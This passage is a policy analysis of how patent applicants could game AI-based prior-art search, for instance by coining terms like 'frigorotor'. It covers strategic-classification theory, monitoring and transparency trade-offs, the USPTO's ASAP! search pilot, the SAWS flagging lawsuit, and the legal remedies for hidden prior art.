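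As an invented example, suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both a student's test and homework scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score. If both scores count equally, an hour of study raises the average by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 1.5, so students study. If the test counts for 80 percent, an hour of cheating raises the average by 2.4 points, more than an hour of study does.

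No choice of weights will work if cheating and copying are too productive. If each added 5 points an hour, a student who spent half an hour on each would gain 2.5 points on each score, more than an hour of study would add. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule can produce the desired effort exactly when people can't swap it for other effort that does better on everything the institution measures. If any rule that never punishes higher scores can produce that effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

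A patent office might want to reward applications that make the prior art easy to find, perhaps with faster examination. Basing the reward on the number of references an applicant lists would encourage padding. The office could instead combine the share of listed references that the examiner uses with a measure of how well the search tool finds those references from the application's text. Padding the list would lower that share, and coined words in the application would lower the search measure.

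But an applicant who leaves out the one fatal document and lists several useful but harmless ones would score just as well on both measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan's test implies that no weighting of the two measures can reward full disclosure. The office would need a third measure that depends on the missing document, such as the result of a later expert search.

In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), each person can do nothing, game the rule or really improve. If improving takes too much effort, everyone who responds games the rule. A stricter threshold can't fix this alone, because moving the threshold changes who responds, but whether they game or improve depends on how much effort each option takes and how well it works. An office might therefore improve applications more by offering a free drafting tool that suggests a field's usual terms, which makes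 clear writing easier, than by setting a stricter standard for clarity.

### Where patent search doesn't fit the theory

In the novelty example, applicants added just enough false score to reach the threshold and then stopped. A ranked list of search results has no threshold. Pushing the decisive reference from 10th place to 50th raises the chance that the examiner won't reach it, and pushing it to 100th raises that chance further. Applicants stop only when more rewriting is no longer worth the effort. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) draws a similar distinction between people who work to pass a classifier and those in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, who always work to raise their score.

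The rank also depends on other documents. As the collection grows, an old patent can slip down the list although nobody has gamed anything.

The nearest equivalent to a higher threshold is to make examiners read further down the list, which takes up the office's staff time. Reading 80 results instead of 50, at two minutes each, adds an hour per application. Doing this for every application would take about 310 full-time staff, the same as an hour of expert advice on each.

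Honest applicants also use new words to describe their inventions. In the subclass that Choudhury and colleagues studied, a rule that marked applications down for unfamiliar vocabulary would have penalized most new patents, including the most original. An unfamiliar word is a good reason to run the extra search with its definition, but it is poor evidence that the applicant is gaming the screening.

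*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) points out that most of the theory also assumes both sides know what can be changed and at what cost. Patent applicants rarely know how the software ranks documents, and the office doesn't know what rewriting costs them. The paper adds that a rule set now can change the costs applicants face later. For instance, if the USPTO began to rely heavily on definitions, law firms would have a reason to build tools for writing unhelpful ones.

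The cost of gaming can also fall for reasons outside the office's control. In the earlier illustration, an applicant with a $5,000 patent lost $1,500 by gaming because the rewriting cost $2,000. If a language model did the rewriting for $20, the applicant would gain $480. Gaming would then be profitable even for minor patents, and a rule designed around a few valuable patents would no longer be enough.

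### Monitoring after the repairs

An office should repeat its tests whenever it or a vendor updates the model, and at fixed intervals in between. Some of the test cases should be new to the developers. If the developers keep tuning the tool to the same 400 applications, its score will rise even if it gets no better on others. The office can replace part of the set each year with newly examined applications, and should keep some old cases to compare results over time.

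It should also watch for changes in applicants' wording. One useful figure is the share of applications in which a claimed part has a name that no earlier patent in the subclass used. Suppose the normal share is 4 percent and 1,000 applications arrive each month. The office would then expect about 40 such applications, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96),

or 6.2. Three standard deviations above the average is a reasonable level for an alarm, which here means 59 or more. Even so, an office that tracked 600 groups of this size would get about one false alarm a month.

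A real rise may only mean that a new technology has arrived. To find out, the office can replace the new names with their definitions and repeat the searches. If the results barely change, the new names are harmless. If older patents rank much higher, the office should search those applications again before it grants them, whatever the applicants intended.

Neither check will reveal a reference that every tool misses. For that, the office needs the expert searches of randomly chosen patents suggested earlier. The experts should be free to use any tool and should not see the original results. Two experts should search for each patent independently, because the overlap between their findings helps to estimate what both missed. Suppose they search for 400 patents. One expert finds a missed decisive reference for 30 of them and the other for 28, with 21 patents in common. Together they have found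 37, and the estimated total is

30 × 28 / 21 = 40,

or 10 percent of the sample. The true figure is probably higher, since a reference that is hard for one expert to find is usually hard for the other too.

At 20 hours each, 800 searches would take 16,000 hours, or between nine and ten full-time staff for a year. An office that oversamples valuable patents has to weight the results by each group's share of all patents. If it takes half the sample from the most valuable 5 percent and finds misses in 15 percent of those and 8 percent of the rest, the overall rate is 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 8, or about 8.4 percent. A simple average of the two rates would give 11.5 percent.

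The office can then check how many of the misses involved wording by repeating the examiner's recorded searches for each of the 37 patents, with plain terms in place of the unusual ones. If this brings the missed reference into the first 50 results for nine of the patents, wording probably contributed to about a quarter of the known misses. Those nine would also be better test cases than any rewritten application, because the examiner actually missed the reference in each one.

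## Decide what applicants may see and what to penalise

An office that has repaired its search software still has to decide how much to tell applicants about it. Outsiders need to know something about the software to check it, but applicants can use the same knowledge to get past it. The office also has to decide which conduct to punish, because the law covers only some ways of hiding prior art.

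### How much to publish

An office could publish how its search tool works, including the code, the training data and the trained model. It could publish only results, such as the tool's recall in each field and the documents it finds for each application. Or it could keep both secret.

A working copy of the tool would help a dishonest applicant most, because they could test as many wordings as they liked. At the 10 percent chance per wording assumed earlier, an applicant who can try 20 wordings has an 88 percent chance of finding one that works. A written description helps much less. The USPTO already publishes one, which lists the tool's inputs and the kinds of data used to train it. An applicant who sees a recall figure of 70 percent for refrigeration learns only that searches in that field miss some relevant documents.

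### Rai's case for limits

Rai argues that a patent office can explain a prior-art search well enough without full transparency, and that full transparency would invite gaming. She calls a decision completely explainable if the people it concerns can understand everything the algorithm did. Both secrecy and complexity can prevent that, and publishing the code removes only the secrecy. The code of a learned system shows how it learned but not what rule it arrived at. Someone who knows the model's goal and which inputs most influenced a result may understand the model better than someone who has only the code, but still couldn't copy it.

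How much explanation an agency owes depends on the stakes. Rai cites a Texas case in which a federal court let teachers pursue a claim against a school district that scored them with a secret formula, because they could lose their jobs over their scores. Patent applicants have a weaker claim to an explanation, since the Constitution protects granted patents as property but not applications.

Applicants can also judge the search by what it finds. If the examiner rejects the ice-cream maker because of the old patent, the applicant can read that patent and argue that its drum is different, so how the examiner found the patent hardly matters. Rai makes an exception for a document from a field so remote that a skilled person would not have consulted it. The office might then have to explain why its software rated the two inventions as similar.

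Rai illustrates the danger of gaming with the Internal Revenue Service, which scores tax returns to decide which to audit. Courts have let it keep the scoring secret because taxpayers could otherwise adjust their returns to avoid an audit. The patent office can't use the same legal exemption because it isn't an enforcement agency, but it could protect a contractor's trade secrets.

The office has been reluctant to do so. In 2018 it told potential vendors that it would not accept black boxes. After failing to win a follow-up contract, a firm called AI Patents named transparency as a sticking point. Mondaq's *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation* reports that officials at an April 2026 session repeatedly said the office's AI must not operate as an unexplained black box.

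Rai would limit only what the public sees. She wants agencies to examine a vendor's algorithm and training data in full, courts to review them privately where necessary, and the public to get performance data.

Her argument is much stronger for documents the search finds than for those it misses. A rejection includes its evidence, but when the search misses a document, nobody has anything to dispute, and the applicant who benefits won't complain. Performance data are the most important item on her list because without them competitors can't tell how often the search fails.

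### What secrecy fails to protect

Secrecy protects a search tool only if applicants can't learn about it some other way. They can already test applications on a similar model, although nobody has shown how well that works for patents. Examiners also now have to put their Similarity Search queries and results in each application's file, which the public can read once the application is published. A company could soon collect hundreds of thousands of these files and use them to train a closer imitation of the office's tool. The office should keep the recording rule because it lets outsiders audit searches, but secrecy will protect the model less each month as more files are published.

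Large firms would benefit most from such an imitation. A firm that files thousands of applications can pay for the model and compare its predictions with the results of the firm's own applications. An inventor who files once has only the office's published description, so secrecy can increase the advantage of the applicants best able to game the system.

Secrecy can also cause errors that an open rule would avoid. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the office raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 because it expected everyone to game the screening. Suppose it keeps the new threshold secret and applicants all guess it is 0.7. Deserving applicants with true scores between 0.6 and 0.7 game the screening to reach 0.7 and fail. Those between 0.7 and 0.8 think they are safe, do nothing and fail too. Guessing 0.1 too low leads to 200 wrongful rejections, where an open rule would lead to none.

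The Kenyan phone experiment is evidence for secrecy, because disclosing the formula made even the robust rule less accurate. But participants saw a short formula and a calculator that predicted their pay. A patent office would have to release a working copy of its tool to give applicants anything similar.

IPWatchdog's *The Case for an Open Source Patent Search System* (2025), a company-sponsored opinion piece, argues that how the office deploys AI will determine whether the public trusts it more or less. That is a good reason to publish tests that outsiders can check, but a weaker reason to release the trained model, since people can judge a search tool by what it misses without running it.

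### The pilot that showed applicants the search

The USPTO tried limited openness in its Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program (ASAP!), which showed participants the results of a machine search before an examiner took up their application. USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), the official notice of 8 October, sets out the terms.

Applicants had to request the search on the day they filed, and only new, ordinary applications qualified, not continuations of earlier ones. The fee was $450, or $180 or $90 for smaller applicants, according to the law firm Finnegan. The tool used the application's classification, description, claims and abstract to search US and foreign patent documents. The office then sent the applicant a list of up to ten documents, ranked by relevance, and put a copy in the application's file.

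The applicant didn't have to reply, but could amend the application, abandon it and recover the search fee and any charges for extra claims, or ask the office to postpone examination. The examiner would later consider the listed documents like any others in the office's search files.

Few applicants joined the USPTO's ASAP! search pilot. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026) reports that by 16 April 2026 the office had received 169 petitions, about one a day, and granted 76. It had planned to accept at least 1,600 and had already doubled that target to 3,200. It had dropped the fee for petitions filed from 23 March (Pfeiper, Pollack and Werber, 2026, *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee*). It also moved the deadline from 20 April to 1 June.

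The programme has since closed. USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program*, the pilot's web page, lists neither a final count nor any findings.

The only public assessment of the lists' quality seems to be an anonymous comment under IPWatchdog's article. The commenter, who claimed to be a patent attorney with a client in the pilot, wrote that three of the ten documents were at best loosely relevant and the other seven were far from relevant. One unverified case can't show how good the lists were, but it does suggest why an applicant might ignore a list.

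### Withdrawing or rewording

Choudhury and colleagues predicted two effects of giving applicants access to such a tool. Some would see that their applications were hopeless and withdraw them, which would save examiners' time. Others would reword their applications until the prior art no longer appeared in the results.

Foley & Lardner's *USPTO's AI Search Pilot May Reshape Patent Filing Strategy* (2026) predicts that clients will respond usefully, by narrowing their claims, clarifying the existing text or dropping weak applications before spending more on them. The law firm also warns that early results may lead applicants to narrow their claims too soon.

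The value of the patent probably affects which choice an applicant makes. Suppose completing examination costs another $3,000. If the patent would be worth $5,000, it pays to continue only when the chance of success is above 60 percent, so many applicants who receive a damaging list would probably stop. For a patent worth $500,000, the threshold falls to 0.6 percent. The pilot could therefore remove many low-value applications but leave the valuable ones, whose owners also gain most from rewording.

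The pilot's design made rewording difficult. The list stays in the file, so an applicant who rewrites the claims can't hide the ten documents from the examiner. Applicants also can't add new matter to the description after filing. They could abandon the application and file a reworded one with a new petition, but they would lose their original filing date, and Foley & Lardner report a limit of three petitions per inventor. If each wording had a 10 percent chance of success, an applicant would have a 27 percent chance of succeeding within three tries, compared with 88 percent within 20.

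However, a dishonest applicant can learn from the list that a trick has already worked. Suppose the applicant has the old patent on the revolving drum, calls the drum a "frigorotor" and receives ten documents without the old patent among them. Applicants normally wait years for that kind of feedback. The old patent could still be 11th, and the examiner may find it. But an office that makes such lists permanent should occasionally run a second search with the coined words replaced by their definitions, and show the result only to the examiner.

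The pilot as designed can't measure either effect, because its participants were volunteers, and applicants who volunteer for an early search may be unusually honest or unusually unsure of their inventions. The office planned to study how the lists affected what applicants did next, and whether it could produce the lists on a large scale.

A better pilot would run the search for every participant but send the list to only a random half before examination. The office could then compare how many in each half abandoned their applications. By the sample-size formula used earlier, with 76 participants the office could detect only a very large rise in abandonment, such as from 2 percent to about 22 percent. With 3,200, it could detect a rise from 2 percent to just under 4 percent.

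To detect rewording, the office could run the original and amended texts through the same version of the tool. If the listed documents drop down the ranking, an expert compares what the two sets of claims cover. If the amended claims are narrower, the applicant has given up some protection, as the office hoped. If they cover the same things as before, the applicant has changed only the wording that the software processes.

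### What secret flags cost applicants

Software that detects odd wording could flag an application for extra scrutiny, and the patent office would have to decide whether to tell the applicant. A lawsuit over an older practice, in which examiners rather than software flagged applications, shows what can go wrong when applicants aren't told.

From 1994, examiners used the Sensitive Application Warning System (SAWS) to alert their managers to applications that might lead to a patent on a sensitive matter. The USPTO says it ended the system in 2015. Two inventors, Gilbert Hyatt and Paul Morinville, sued the office in 2019 and allege that it has revived the practice. IPWatchdog's *Is the USPTO Flagging Selected Patent Applications for Extra Scrutiny—Again?* describes a brief they filed in February 2026.

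Hyatt and Morinville allege that the office could flag an application for possible publicity, broad claims with an old filing date, or the applicant's identity. They also allege that the office didn't tell applicants about a flag or the reasons for it, had no set procedure for removing one, and could not grant a patent while it remained. These are allegations, not court findings. The article is an opinion piece by a lawyer who once represented another inventor against the office.

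That inventor was Gordon Gould, a laser pioneer who applied for a patent in 1959 and received one of the resulting patents in 1987. In 1981 a court let him argue that the office had treated his application differently from others, after the office disclosed that it had consulted the Department of Justice about his case. His 28-year wait doesn't show how much delay flagging causes, because he also spent years in contests with companies over who had invented what first.

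Secrecy is a problem in this dispute whichever side is right. If the office revived the flags, applicants can't answer an accusation they have never seen. If it didn't, it has no easy way to convince them. Nearly seven years after suing, the inventors were still asking the court to order the office to hand over evidence, because otherwise they would have to take the office's word.

Software could create many more such cases. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 applications are written to game the screening, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 900 gamed applications and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85 percent of its flags would be wrong. An office that delayed every flagged application would mostly be penalising honest applicants for unusual vocabulary.

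A flag should therefore lead only to an extra search, within the normal time for examination. The file should record which words caused the flag and what the search found, and the applicant should be able to reply. The office can do this without revealing how many unusual words trigger the detector.

The office could divide access as follows. The table is a proposal, not current practice.

| Information | Applicant | Public | Auditors and courts |
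|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, inputs and kinds of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recall in each field, after every update | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documents found for an application | Yes | Once the application is public | Yes |
| A flag and the words that caused it | Yes | Once the application is public | Yes |
| Recall for each kind of altered wording | After repairs | After repairs | Yes |
| Trained model, test applications and alarm levels | No | No | Yes |

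The office should delay publishing recall for each kind of altered wording, because applicants could use the breakdown to game the screening. If the office reported that hyphens had no effect but redefined words cut recall by 20 points, applicants would know to call a rotating drum a "carriage" instead of a "rotating-drum". Auditors should see the breakdown immediately, so that the office can't use the delay to avoid fixing the screening tool.

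### Which choices the law reaches

Applicants can breach the duty of candour by leaving out known prior art, however they learned of it. Pfeiper and colleagues point out that this includes documents on a pilot list. The lawyers advise checking how relevant each document is, even though the office doesn't require applicants to list them again.

Under the pilot, the examiner of a continuing application, which builds on an earlier one, won't necessarily consider documents that appeared only on the earlier application's list. An applicant could therefore keep a damaging document out of the later examination by not mentioning it. But the list proves that the office sent the applicant the document, which would make it hard to claim in court not to have known about it.

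If an applicant deceives the office, for example by hiding a document, a company later sued for infringing the patent can ask the court to find inequitable conduct. The court can then refuse to enforce the whole patent, including claims that the document doesn't affect. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the Federal Circuit made inequitable conduct hard to prove. The company must normally show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the office would have refused a claim if it had known of the document. It must also show that the applicant knew of the document, knew it was important and deliberately withheld it.

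Renaming the drum isn't a lie, so the penalty doesn't apply to renaming alone. But renaming can help to prove an intent to deceive. If e-mails show that an applicant found the old patent on Monday, renamed its own drum on Tuesday and never disclosed the patent, a judge would have little reason to believe that the omission was an oversight.

Rai counts rejecting vague claims among the easier ways to improve patents, because the examiner only has to read the application. An examiner can reject a claim for using an undefined term such as "frigorotor", but the applicant can overcome the rejection by adding a definition if the original description supports one. The rejection is still useful, because the examiner can then use the definition to search for prior art.

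A challenge after grant can correct a miss, whatever its cause, if someone finds the decisive reference. In the first nine months, a challenger can ask the office for a post-grant review on almost any ground, including lack of clarity. After that, they can ask for an inter partes review, which covers only novelty and obviousness, based only on patents and printed publications. Challengers can also go to court, where they need clear and convincing evidence.

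The office can also decline to hear a challenge, which weakens the deterrent. IPWatchdog's article on flagging describes the director's discretion to refuse an inter partes review as essentially unbridled. In the earlier illustration, the very valuable patent had a 40 percent chance of failing later, and gaming was worth $998,000 to its owner. If fewer reviews halved that chance, the expected loss would fall from $10 million to $5 million. Gaming raised the chance of a miss by ten percentage points, so its gain would rise by a tenth of that $5 million reduction, to about $1.5 million.

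Padding the reference list can also help an applicant oppose a later review of the patent. US law (35 U.S.C. § 325(d)) lets the director refuse a review because the office already received the same document. An applicant who lists the old patent among 149 others may therefore keep the examiner from reading it and later argue that the office has already seen it.

| Applicant's choice | Penalty for deceiving the office | Rejection for unclear claims | Challenge after grant |
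|---|---|---|---|
| Coining or redefining words | Not by itself | Only if the meaning is unclear | Yes, if someone finds the reference |
| Leaving out known prior art | Yes, with proof of intent | No | Yes, if someone finds the reference |
| Adding irrelevant references | Hard to apply, since the applicant disclosed the document | No | Yes, but the office may decline to hear it |
| Wording claims to reach other examiners | Not by itself | Only if the meaning is unclear | Yes, if someone finds the reference |

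Apart from legal costs, a successful challenge over prior art takes away only claims that the office should never have allowed, which may not be enough to deter gaming. In the earlier illustration, the very valuable patent was worth $20 million and losing it cost $25 million, so gaming stopped paying only if the chance of losing it reached about 80 percent (20 / 25). A penalty for gaming that raised the loss to $40 million would lower that threshold to about 50 percent (20 / 40). But a court can add such a penalty only if it can tell gaming from clumsy drafting.

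### What to do about a coined word

Applicants may lawfully define their own terms, so a patent office can't penalise them for using an invented word like "frigorotor", but it can make the word less useful for hiding prior art.

The easiest step is for the examiner to ask the applicant what the word means. US rules (37 C.F.R. § 1.105) already let an examiner require information that is reasonably necessary to examine an application, so the examiner could ask what others in the field call a frigorotor and search for those names. But the applicant can reply that it doesn't know, and the office has to accept that as a complete answer.

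A new rule could require every application to include a short glossary that defines each unusual name in the claims and gives its most common equivalent. The search tool could use the definitions and equivalents from the start. Honest applicants would need a few minutes for each word. Those with a new part could state that they know of no other name for it, and the office should accept that answer without a penalty, because original inventions often need new words.

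The applicant would also certify that the glossary is accurate to the best of its knowledge. Choosing an odd word isn't deceptive, but certifying that it has no common equivalent is a statement of fact, so the law could reach an applicant who knows it is false. Under *Therasense*, filing an unmistakably false affidavit is serious enough that the challenger doesn't have to prove it affected the office's decision. Courts would have to decide whether a false glossary falls under the same exception.

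A competitor could check the certificate against the company's own documents. If a sales brochure printed a month before filing calls the part a "rotating drum", the company will struggle to explain why it told the office that a frigorotor had no other name.
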